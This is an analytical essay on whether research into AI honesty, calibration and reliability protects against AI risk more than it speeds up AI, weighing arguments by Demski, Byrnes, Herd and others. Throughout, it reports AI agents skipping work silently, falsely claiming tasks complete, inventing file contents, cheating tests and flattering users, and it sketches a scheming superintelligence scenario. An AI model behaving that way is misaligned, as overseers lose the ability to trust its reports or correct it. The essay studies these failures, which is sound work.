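# Whether honest and reliable AI systems protect against AI risk more than they speed up AI

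## What honesty, reliability and capability spillover mean

Research on AI honesty and reliability tries to make AI systems report accurately what they know and what they have done, state how sure they are, and make fewer mistakes. Many AI safety researchers see this work as protective, because anyone who oversees an AI system has to rely on much of its output. The same research also makes the systems more useful, and useful systems earn money, attract investment and help to build their successors, so the work may hasten the dangers it aims to prevent. Whether a project protects against AI risk more than it speeds up AI depends a lot on what it improves, and everyday words like "honest", "accurate" and "reliable" blur together properties that a system can have separately in practice.

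### One skipped experiment, four possible faults

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a typical failure in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt had asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to reproduce the paper on the "reversal curse" and then try some further tests, as a small research project. The reversal curse is the finding that a language model that learns "A is B" often cannot work out that "B is A". Greenblatt told the model that it was working autonomously and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning the gaps in its output. These were typically the harder parts, where the model was more likely to fail and no simple program could check the result. Yet when Greenblatt asks in such cases whether the model completed the full instructions,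 it immediately answers that it did not.

An agent's false report of success could have several different causes. The agent may not know how to do the hard part. This is a gap in ability, and closing it requires a more capable model or better information.

Or the agent may botch the experiment without realizing it and report the result in good faith. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a similar case. The model was monitoring a software release and reported "no error signal at all", because it had searched for one error name while about 77,000 errors accumulated under another.

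Worse, an agent may know about a failure and not report it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives the example of a broken download tool. An honest agent reports that the download failed, while a dishonest one invents the contents, saves them as a file and reports success.

Finally, the agent may stop early even though it could have done the hard part, or at least made a decent attempt at it. This is a fault even when the agent is open about it. Greenblatt says of the reversal-curse project that a note admitting the gaps would have been much better than silence, but that skipping the work without a good reason would still have been misbehaviour.

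The reversal-curse case may be a mixture of not trying and not saying, but the model's quick answer to a direct question is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Perhaps the model represented the gap all along, or registered it only when the question made it reread its transcript. Greenblatt leaves this open. The software release is also unclear, because the model could easily have checked for other errors and did not.

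*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids part of this difficulty by comparing an agent's report with its logs, which doesn't require a theory of what the model believes. It looks for certainty about things that, based on the logs, the agent could not verify, errors that appear in the logs but not in the summary, and claims of work that never happened.

The remedies also differ in how much they speed up AI. Teaching a model to do the hard part is ordinary capability research. Getting it to write "I skipped this" adds little ability, although it saves the user time. Getting it to attempt the hard part uses ability it already has. For someone worried about the pace of AI development, this may be nearly as bad as creating new ability.

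### Truthful, honest, calibrated, reliable

The standard definitions come from work that predates today's agents. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

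An AI system that is honest and undeluded is also truthful, because it states what it believes and what it believes is true. A developer can therefore make a model more truthful by improving what it knows or by bringing what it says into line with what it already knows. Much of the dispute over honesty research arises because improving what a model knows is hard to tell apart from making it more capable.

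Honesty and truthfulness can each occur without the other. A funding call for research on truthful and honest AI, which Evans wrote with input from several other researchers, gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but wrong if it says so, and accurate but dishonest if it answers "round" to score better on a science quiz. Staying accurate but dishonest would be hard across a whole range of topics, because the system would have to keep giving true answers despite its false beliefs. This is presumably why Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest too.

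A system that has no beliefs and never says anything meets all these definitions, so honesty alone is not enough. Under the funding call, systems should also be knowledgeable and candid, meaning willing to answer as well as they can. This is one reason honesty research is hard to separate from making systems more useful.

It can also be unclear what an AI system believes. Evans gives the example of the early language model GPT-3 predicting that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no", which leaves open whether GPT-3 knows that the answer is yes. Partly because of such puzzles, Evans and colleagues recommend that society enforce a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. A developer who wanted a lying system could build one whose beliefs nobody can read. A rule that punished only dishonesty would also favour systems that come to believe whatever falsehoods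 they benefit from stating. And a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false. Teams of AI agents can go wrong in a similar way. After the software release above, Claude relayed a line from another agent and counted an unrelated alert as part of the failure, without checking the timing, though the alert had gone off more than three minutes before the change went live. The standard Evans and colleagues propose is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

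This is advice about what to regulate. For safety research, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) lean the other way in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, favouring honesty and calibration because they consider plain accuracy a capability. The two recommendations are compatible, since regulators want something outsiders can check and safety researchers want to work on what capability research won't deliver by itself.

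A lie is a statement that a model generates although it represents that statement as false. This definition doesn't require proof of an intent to deceive. Evans and colleagues instead define lies as falsehoods that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, whatever the system believes. A confabulation, often called a hallucination, is a fluent false answer or explanation that comes with no signal that it is a guess. In an example from Anthropic, Claude was looking for bugs in a feature that stores login credentials. It wrote that a name clash could let one customer's requests go through with another customer's credentials, but it had opened a test session to investigate this and then done nothing in it. Repeating a popular error is different from both lying and confabulating. When GPT-3 wrote that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it was imitating people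 who say so.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Evans distinguishes the probability a model gives to a string of words, such as "next week it will rain", from the probability it gives to rain, which is what people usually care about. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

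Reliability is doing a task correctly and consistently, including under unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure it in "nines". A process that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. An extra nine matters a lot for agents that work through long tasks. If a task has 100 steps, any single error is fatal, and errors are independent, an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes about 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes about 90% of the time. Because more reliability lets an agent complete tasks it would usually fail, some people regard reliability as the same thing as capability.

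Slop is output that looks good on inspection but is wrong or empty. Overselling is reporting work as more complete or successful than it is. Both are most likely to go unnoticed on hard-to-check tasks, where no automatic test exists and even experts struggle to tell good work from bad.

### Capability spillover and differential progress

Capability spillover is the gain in general AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a capabilities externality and illustrate it with a graph of general capability against some measure of safety. A researcher who starts from an existing model can raise the safety measure alone or raise both. Raising both makes the model smarter, which can help it do damage as well as avoid it, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

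Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model met in training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, models that classify pictures more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. So a team could build a better classifier and present its higher anomaly score as safety progress, even though any capabilities team would have produced the same gain anyway. Other methods raise the anomaly score without much change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for those. The same confusion can arise with truthfulness, since a model that has learned more facts will state fewer falsehoods even if nobody has worked on its honesty.

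The underlying idea is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology. *Differential progress*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the proposal from technology to any progress that raises or lowers risk.

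Work on honesty or reliability is differentially protective when it removes more risk than it adds. It can remove risk, for instance, by making failures easier to catch, and it adds risk when the accompanying gain in capability leads to more powerful systems being built sooner. Most safety papers show only that a project removes some risk, which is not enough to establish that it is differentially protective.

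Both quantities should also be measured against what would have happened without the project. Suppose an AI company would have fixed some calibration problem on its own a year later. An outside team that fixes it now is responsible for only one year of benefit and one year of acceleration. The project then helps on balance only if having the fix a year early improves safety more than it speeds up AI development. Redwood Research applies a similar test to work on sloppy AI output. Such work passes only if AI companies would not have done it later anyway, or if having it sooner is quite valuable.

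Measuring *H* is the hard part. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to test each method on both the safety measure and stand-ins for general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari game scores. This is better than intuition, but it measures only part of the harm, because a method that changes no benchmark score can still make a product easier to sell.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

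AI agents now do much of the coding at the leading AI companies and a growing share of the research. In June 2026 Anthropic reported using Mythos 5 extensively in its daily research and engineering, although it judged the model not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41, falsely reported work as done or verified in 16, and invented details it had never observed in 3. Anthropic used Claude to find these cases, so the counts exclude any that Claude missed. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Even at a rate of one or two percent, false reports accumulate when agents build on each other's work. That work increasingly includes automated alignment research, in which AI systems largely carry out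 the research on making AI safe. Redwood Research says the best current plan for managing AI risk depends strongly on it. The same agents also work on making AI more capable, so a fix for false reports would help both efforts.

There are roughly three views on what to do about this. Some people think honesty is protective enough to justify some acceleration, because oversight, testing and automated alignment research all need outputs that people can trust. Others think reliability mainly speeds up AI, because it removes the main obstacle to deploying AI more widely and competing harder over it. A third group thinks the effect depends on the kind of work, since a method for exposing what a model already represents has little in common with one for getting more tasks right.

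## The case that honest systems make other safety work trustworthy

People who think honest AI is worth some acceleration in AI progress often worry about accidents that happen without any AI system intending harm. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, described such an accident in a post criticising research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they deliberately work against their overseers. Abram Demski (2025) quotes Wentworth's account in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* and argues that it gives safety researchers a reason to work on making AI less sloppy.

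In Wentworth's scenario, an AI company builds a system that can greatly speed up research, both on making AI more capable and on aligning it, which means getting it to pursue what people want. The company's alignment team asks the system how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The system produces slop, but the team can't easily tell, because it has only worked on weaker systems and nobody can test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The team concludes that it has the answer. The company implements the false solution and lets its AI improve itself faster, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late.

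Wentworth considers this a more typical path to catastrophe than scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. On this view, most of the danger comes from later, stronger systems, so early systems matter mostly for whether they help people solve alignment in time. Demski finds this view plausible.

The scenario is a story about bad research, and it supports work on honesty only with some further premises:

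1. Safety will increasingly rest on AI outputs that people cannot fully check.
2. A system that confabulates or oversells hides its failures in exactly those outputs.
3. Honesty turns the hidden failures into visible ones.
4. Safety work gains more from this than capability work does, because capability work gets quick feedback that exposes errors anyway and safety work often doesn't.

Without the last of these, honesty would help both kinds of research equally, and the company in Wentworth's story might just reach the dangerous point sooner.

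### Work that people cannot fully check

Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the growing use of AI to build AI has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is partly describing his own company.

Fast work can still be easy to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't specify what makes something a bus. The worrying tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment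 research is full of them.

Under one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Every round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the agent a real chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it does any. Researchers instead run honesty tests, experiment on models they have deliberately made misaligned, and look for warning signs in a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how much this evidence reveals about the agent they want to deploy.

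At first, humans would make that judgement while agents wrote code and ran experiments. Later, agents would also invent the measures of success and write more of the assessments, and the humans would be roughly like a funding body reading the results of a grant. Even the early stage requires a good deal of trust, because an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what it sees and how to present it.

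In other sciences, later work corrects bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and then special relativity changed their minds. But if alignment researchers are too optimistic about an agent, their company may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

Some alignment research is easier to check than this. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) is especially optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. Carlsmith suggests doing a huge amount of that work to help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. So the premise holds for only part of safety work, but that part includes the question the team asks in Wentworth's scenario.

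Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate research by its result or by the process that produced it, and that they usually do both. If they can't judge the result, they have to rely more on the process, which here means relying on the AI system. If the system accurately reports what it did and where it is unsure, they have some evidence for judging its work.

### How failures stay hidden

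There is now quite a lot of evidence that AI agents conceal incomplete work. Greenblatt's complaint about skipped experiments was one person's impression, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar. The researchers gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the jobs were feasible, and the files were small enough for each model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

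Agents still failed to cover every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading, usually because it claimed a complete review and otherwise because it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose large, tangled sets of files after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

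Research agents do much the same. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes a study of ten models in the same coding tool. Of the 849 failed runs, 641 ended with a message that the work was complete. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks and counted 625 cases of overclaiming and 484 gaps between the report and the work done, but only 125 cases of hallucinated results.

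*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents misreport real results more often than they make results up. The study covered 135 papers that nine AI agents had written on open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the papers for integrity, but this count is uncertain because a second judge passed twice as many papers as the first on a sample of 30. The researchers' hand check of 256 numbers is more useful. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who searched the files for such a number would usually find it and be reassured. When the researchers tried this simple test, it accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers.

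All of these studies cover tasks where somebody could find out the truth, generally from the agent's logs or files. They show that agents hide failures, but not that the failures accumulate where people can't check, which the argument depends on. It is hard to see how any study could count errors that nobody can find.

The main reason to expect this is how developers train models. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would alert the model that it is being tested. Smyth and colleagues explain overclaiming in a similar way. On an easy task, an agent can do the work and truthfully say so. A long or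 tedious task takes more effort to do, but no more effort to claim as done. If the grader sees only the report, an honest admission may even score worse than a false claim. OpenAI has blamed graders of this kind for false statements that its o3 model made about its own actions.

Some test results fit this account. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 in 29% of cases falsely said it had finished. But the tests make these tasks easy to check, even though they are impossible to do. The premise is plausible and its mechanism is well understood, but there is little direct evidence from tasks that are hard to check.

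### What flagging failures would achieve

Honest reports help an alignment team tell sound research from flawed research. Suppose an AI system gives the team 100 research results, 60 sound and 40 flawed. If the system reports every result as a success, 60% of its reports are accurate, but the team doesn't know which.

Now suppose the system flags 80% of the flawed results as doubtful, and also flags 5% of the sound ones by mistake. That makes 32 flawed results and 3 sound ones. Of the 65 unflagged results, 57 are sound, or about 88%. The system hasn't produced any more sound work than before. To reach 88% without flags, it would have to produce about 88 sound results out of 100 instead of 60, which would be a big increase in capability.

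Flags also save the team's time. Say the team can examine 35 results closely and recognise any flaws in them. It will find about 14 of the 40 flaws if it picks results at random, and 32 if it examines the flagged ones.

All this depends on the system flagging most of its flawed work. If it flagged only 20%, the unflagged pile would hold 57 sound results and 32 flawed ones, so 64% of it would be sound, barely better than with no flags. The team might even be worse off if seeing some flags led it to trust all the unflagged work. For Wentworth's scenario, the relevant rate is how often the system flags flawed conceptual alignment work, where it is least likely to recognise its own mistakes.

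The file-review study gives a real example of honesty without competence. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group. Smyth and colleagues note, though, that a user who read those reports would at least know not to assume the files were clean.

Even an honest system can only flag problems that it represents in some way. An agent that copies a number from the wrong experiment may well treat that number as the right one. Checking where the number came from would help more in this case than honesty training. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does this by using the text around each number to work out which result in the agent's files it should match. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to a proper source. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the others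 were fine too, so a number that fails the check only needs a closer look.

Errors can also arise when people combine results that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper alone would halve the odds that the agent is scheming. Ten independent papers would cut the odds about a thousandfold. But if all ten depend entirely on the shared theory, they might together provide little more evidence than one. Even if each paper reported its own uncertainty honestly, a team that didn't notice the shared assumption would end up far too confident.

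Somebody also has to act on the warning. Demski says that the case for reducing slop partly depends on it being much better for an early transformative AI to answer "I don't know" than to produce something convincing and wrong. This wouldn't be true for a company so keen to proceed that it didn't care whether its own AI thought it was safe. Demski agrees that, in that case, sharing almost any insight that could raise capability would be a bad idea. So the argument for honesty assumes that AI companies are at least somewhat cautious and would slow down if their own systems told them they had no solution.

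### Why safety might gain more than capability

Capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. If an AI assistant gives them a bad idea, the benchmark score won't go up and they will drop it. Alignment researchers have no equivalent score for whether a deployed model would do something terrible. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay adds that people can ultimately judge capability by objective measures such as revenue or chip production, and that they can recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable and try again.

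To see why this could matter, suppose a capability team receives an identical batch of 100 results but has an automatic test that catches 90% of flawed results and never rejects a sound one. The test works equally well on flagged and unflagged results. The table gives the share of the remaining results that are sound.

| | No flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment team with no test | 60 of 100 (60%) | 57 of 65 (88%) |
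| Capability team with a test | 60 of 64 (94%) | 57 of about 58 (99%) |

Honest flags raise the alignment team's figure by 28 percentage points but the capability team's by only 5, because the capability team already had a way to find out when it was wrong.

The table supports the claim that the same honesty is worth more to people who have no other way to catch errors. It does not prove that honesty protects against AI risk more than it speeds up AI. The capability team also saves money because it no longer has to test the 35 flagged results, and the saving could be large if each test is an expensive training run. The table also doesn't measure how much an extra percentage point of trust reduces risk, or how much sooner it brings dangerous systems.

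Demski thinks the important contrast is between short-term and long-term effects, which only partly matches the contrast between capability and alignment. People can quickly test whether a proposed improvement to an AI system works now, but it is much harder to test what it will lead to after several more rounds of development. When a sloppy AI suggests improvements that don't work, they do little harm because people discard them. The harmful suggestions are the ones that seem to work and go wrong later. Developers can also train an AI on short-term results, so it will probably become less sloppy about those first. This would explain how an AI could be good enough to speed up its own development and still be hopeless at judging whether that development is safe.

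Demski's version seems better, and it slightly changes the conclusion. Alignment work that can be tested quickly, such as finding prompts that make a model misbehave, would gain relatively little from honest reporting. Capability work with slow feedback, such as choosing a research direction that will take a year to pay off, could gain a lot. So an honesty method will favour safety most if it works on long-term questions. If it only improves reports on quickly testable tasks, it may do little for safety beyond what testing already does.

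A commenter on Demski's post, trying to reconstruct the argument, illustrated it with a trade of about three days' progress on capabilities that help safety research for one day's progress on dangerous ones, though the figure doesn't come from any measurement. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thinks the ratio is closer to one to one, because the ability to understand things correctly is what makes AI dangerous.

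### Demski's coherent AI

Demski came to this problem partly out of frustration with using language models for mathematical research in early 2025. The models kept producing plausible proofs that assumed what they were meant to prove. The main difference with better models was that their errors took longer to catch. Models have improved enormously at mathematics since then, so the example is out of date. Computers can also check mathematical proofs, so the worry that models become convincing faster than they become truthful now applies mainly to work with no such check.

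The remedy Demski suggests is to make AI systems "coherent" in a fairly broad sense, with four properties as illustrations:

- The system's values should hold up everywhere. A model that reasons well about morality when someone asks should apply the same concepts when it is doing something apparently unrelated, such as programming.
- Its beliefs should propagate. If it knows something in one context, it shouldn't seem to forget it in another.
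- It should prefer reasons to rationalisations. It should correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and give up on an answer if it can't reach it by valid steps.
- It should know the limits of its knowledge. Demski thinks models confabulate because they have no natural way to separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what to say next.

Demski takes inspiration from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It is an open question whether anyone can turn this theory into a method for improving language models, and Demski calls the whole proposal conjectural.

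The four properties differ a lot in how much they would speed up AI. A model that can identify gaps in its knowledge could be more honest without being much better at anything else, but one that applies all its knowledge to every problem would be much more capable, and many companies would pay for it. Demski accepts this and argues that safety researchers should sometimes work on things that look like capabilities.

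Asked for a concrete example, Demski imagined two worlds. In both, a researcher invents a form of "belief propagation" for language models, a practical method that gets a model to use what it knows almost everywhere that knowledge is relevant.

In World A, the researcher keeps the method, belief propagation, secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later a new model, GPT-7, proposes safety measures that are superhumanly convincing but inadequate, and they become the standard approach. By then it is too late to publish belief propagation, because nobody would notice it amid the noise. Companies keep scaling up their systems, and after a few more rounds of development they have a superintelligence that schemes against them. Soon no humans are left.

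In World B, the researcher publishes the method, and it replaces reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main basis for reasoning models. Two years later, GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically instead of arguing for them, and good arguments beat bad ones much more often than before. AI progress is faster overall, but considerably safer.

The story is useful because it shows what someone would have to believe to publish the method. The most important belief is that the method makes GPT-7 judge its safety proposals realistically. Demski stipulates this and admits that the invention is unrealistically good. If GPT-7's training still rewarded persuasion, the method could instead make it better at using everything it knows to persuade people. The story also doesn't estimate how much sooner superintelligence arrives in World B. Publishing looks like a good bet if the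 difference is a few weeks, but if it is the whole two years, people in World B get more sensible advice with almost no time to act on it. The story also assumes that nobody else discovers the method during World A's two years of secrecy, which seems unlikely for something so valuable.

### Teaching models to monitor their own thinking

Seth Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, suggests that current systems are missing skills in metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Working out that three plus negative five is negative two takes ordinary cognition, while noticing that it would be wise to double-check the answer takes metacognition. Much of the skill is remembering to do this at the right moment. Herd, who has a background in neuroscience, thinks people overlook these skills because practice has made them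 automatic.

The evidence that models lack the skills to manage their own thinking comes mainly from 2025. A study by Kargupta and colleagues, which Herd relies on, compared people thinking aloud as they solved problems with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more of their effort managing their own thinking, while models often rechecked claims they had already verified. AbstentionBench, a test that includes unanswerable questions, found that models trained to reason were often worse than others at declining to answer. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a confident answer.

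Researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity and found signals that correlate with whether an answer is correct, but the models seemed to make little use of these signals. This suggests that developers could make models more honest without making them much more capable, by getting them to report doubts they already represent. However, the signals carried over poorly from one topic to another.

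Herd expects better metacognition to help with alignment in two ways, one of which is reducing errors in alignment research. Herd imagines a system that reads several hundred papers and posts on alignment and maps who has answered which argument, where the real disagreements are and which claims people merely assume. A policymaker could ask it what alignment researchers agree on. Herd thinks an early 2026 model's answer would be beautifully written but probably wrong, in ways that only someone who had done the reading would spot. Herd also thinks the model would tend to agree too readily with whoever was asking.

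The other benefit of metacognition is steadier behaviour. People often feel an urge to shout at someone and then think better of it. A model with similar habits might notice, before it rigged a software test, that doing so went against most of its training and instructions. Herd thinks this will matter more as AI systems gain long-term memory, since a system that can record new goals for itself can drift away from its old ones. Metacognition could help a model notice when it is about to save an odd new goal as a high priority. It would help the model act more consistently on the good values it mostly has, but it wouldn't give the model those values.

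Herd acknowledges that better metacognition has downsides. It would make models more capable, bring self-improving AI closer, and appeal to businesses, which want reliable systems. In a model with bad values, it would make misbehaviour more competent and might help hide the problem. Herd hesitated to publish but went ahead because developers were already working on metacognition, and because it seemed probably good on balance for metacognition to arrive before other capabilities.

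A commenter on Herd's post suggested that slop might fall sharply in coding, where tests penalize it, but only slightly in conversation, because developers reward models for pleasing the people they talk to and better self-monitoring wouldn't change that. Herd called this an excellent point and agreed that gains could be confined to coding, but expects many metacognitive skills to carry over to other kinds of reasoning. If they don't, better metacognition would speed up the building of AI systems while leaving conceptual alignment research about as sloppy as before. Herd doesn't claim to know whether the improvements can outpace the capability gains they enable, and considers this the key uncertainty.

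## The case that reliability work mainly speeds up AI

Demski's proposal drew a good deal of criticism from people who share his worries about AI. Much of it came from Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms. His side of the exchange, from early 2025, appears in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. Byrnes thinks that reducing slop is more or less the same as making AI more powerful, and that safety researchers who work on it therefore mostly bring the danger closer.

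### Whether slop is just weakness

Byrnes considers "AI that produces slop" almost a synonym for AI that doesn't work very well. Demski treats power and sloppiness as separate, so an AI could be powerful enough to be dangerous and still produce plausible nonsense. Byrnes finds this incoherent because Demski's World A ends with no humans left, and an AI that could bring that about would have to be very good at carrying out an ambitious plan.

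Byrnes sees a similar problem in Wentworth's scenario, where the company's AI has worthless ideas about safety, yet the company can use it to make AI rapidly stronger. Byrnes asks why the AI's ideas for self-improvement wouldn't be worthless too.

Demski thinks the first objection misunderstands the timing, because the AI that kills everyone in World A is a much stronger successor to the sloppy AI. Demski answers the second objection with the point from the previous section that quick tests let a company discard the bad ideas for self-improvement. A sloppy AI would be useless for self-improvement only if applying existing ideas offered no more easy gains, which Demski finds implausible.

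These replies meet both objections. Demski also gives an example of how people can overrate an AI that does well on whatever they test first. A developer on Discord tried a tool that was supposed to build whole applications from a prompt, and after a few simple examples said it was like magic. Over the next few hours the developer's updates became steadily less excited, and the developer finally concluded that the tool mainly worked well on the kind of simple example people try first. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, before anyone notices the problem. This could happen even if the tools got no better at unfamiliar problems, as long as training made them better at earning good feedback.

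Byrnes also considers a model that knows the right answer but tells people what they want to hear. Byrnes says such an AI is in effect just mediocre, and its hidden knowledge matters only if it is scheming. Demski agrees that current training encourages flattery and motivated reasoning but doesn't claim that a sloppy AI has a super-powerful one hidden inside it.

In *All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous commenter Towards_Keeperhood made points on both sides of the argument. One was that a sloppy AI can speed up capability research much more easily than it can produce good alignment ideas. Byrnes replied that weak AIs can also speed up capability research more easily than they can solve alignment, but that it would be absurd to conclude that people should build extraordinarily powerful AIs right now to solve it.

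This is a good reply to Demski's "belief propagation", which would make a model stronger at almost everything, but a worse one to honesty research in general. A weak system doesn't have to produce slop. It can say that it can't solve a problem, which makes it no stronger but keeps people from mistaking its output for a solution.

### Whether "I don't know" would change anything

Byrnes accepts that an AI could admit failure but doubts that this would help much. Byrnes argues that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building one of any kind, partly because people can build one of any kind by trial and error. So they will be able to build one before they know how to align it, with or without AI assistants. The assistants might fail to solve alignment by producing convincing nonsense, by saying "I don't know", or by being misaligned themselves. Byrnes doesn't think it matters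 which, because somebody will build the superintelligence anyway.

Byrnes adds that people can be overconfident without any help from AI. His example is Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who, in Byrnes's view, already wrongly believes he has solved the alignment problem.

Demski concedes that honesty is worth little if companies would ignore a warning from their own AI, so the disagreement is partly about how companies behave. In 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and cofounders from several leading companies, signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This suggests that at least some company leaders would take a warning seriously. But signing a statement is much easier than halting a project because a model says it doesn't know how to make its successor safe.

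### One day of safety for one day of danger

Byrnes divides work that makes AI more useful for safety research into work that addresses whatever is holding back dangerous AI and work that doesn't. JargonBot, a feature of the web forum LessWrong that explains technical terms, is in the second group. It helps safety researchers slightly and has almost no chance of speeding up anything dangerous. Byrnes is happy with work like this, and more generally with getting help from weak AIs in thinking clearly, provided that it doesn't offer an easy way to make those AIs dangerous.

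Other work brings useful and dangerous capabilities forward by the same amount, because they are the same capabilities. Byrnes compares this to alignment researchers hibernating for six months so that they wake up to better AI assistants. They would lose six months of work, and the assistants would be no further ahead of dangerous AI than before. Speeding up all of AI by six months leaves the researchers in the same position.

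Demski's critics and defenders disagree about which kind of work reduces slop. Byrnes bases his one-to-one ratio on the claim that the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence is AI's inability to form coherent and correct understandings of any complex domain. Gaining that ability, he says, "basically amounts to anti-slop". An AI that could work out a correct theory of alignment could presumably also work out how to design better chips or win a war.

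In *All of Mateusz Bagiński's Comments + Replies*, Bagiński tries to reconstruct Demski's argument. He mostly agrees about the obstacle but doesn't agree that the ratio follows. An AI might understand what safety research needs, and perhaps a few neighbouring subjects, without mastering all the domains that would make it dangerous. It might not even need to reason well about minds. It could produce many clever new mathematical concepts and leave a human researcher to pick out the good ones. Bagiński doesn't think mathematics is the main thing holding safety research back, so this is a modest example. Models have since become much better at both mathematics and AI research, so this progress doesn't clearly favour either side.

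Replying to Byrnes, Demski starts by picturing all the tasks people might want an AI to do as a landscape, with easy tasks in the centre and harder ones further out. AI's abilities spread outward from the centre. If a system extrapolates badly, meaning it struggles with problems unlike those it has learned to solve, its ability drops off suddenly, so it solves one task almost perfectly and fails completely at another that looks only slightly harder. If it extrapolates well, its ability falls off gradually.

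Demski agrees that better extrapolation would probably make AI's abilities spread a lot faster. People don't see where an AI's abilities drop off sharply, because they watch it do superbly on everything they can easily test and assume it does nearly as well on the rest. An AI that can't detect its own weaknesses may also overestimate its abilities, which is especially dangerous once AIs are improving AIs.

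This explains why reducing slop might prevent a catastrophic mistake, but Byrnes asked why it would help safety more than it speeds up AI. Demski's own remark about abilities spreading faster gives Byrnes some support. The argument also suggests a simpler remedy. If the danger is that people make catastrophic mistakes without noticing, an AI that flags where its understanding runs out could help, even if it can't go any further. Byrnes's claim about the main obstacle concerns understanding itself, so it is a weaker argument against work that only gets a model to report those limits.

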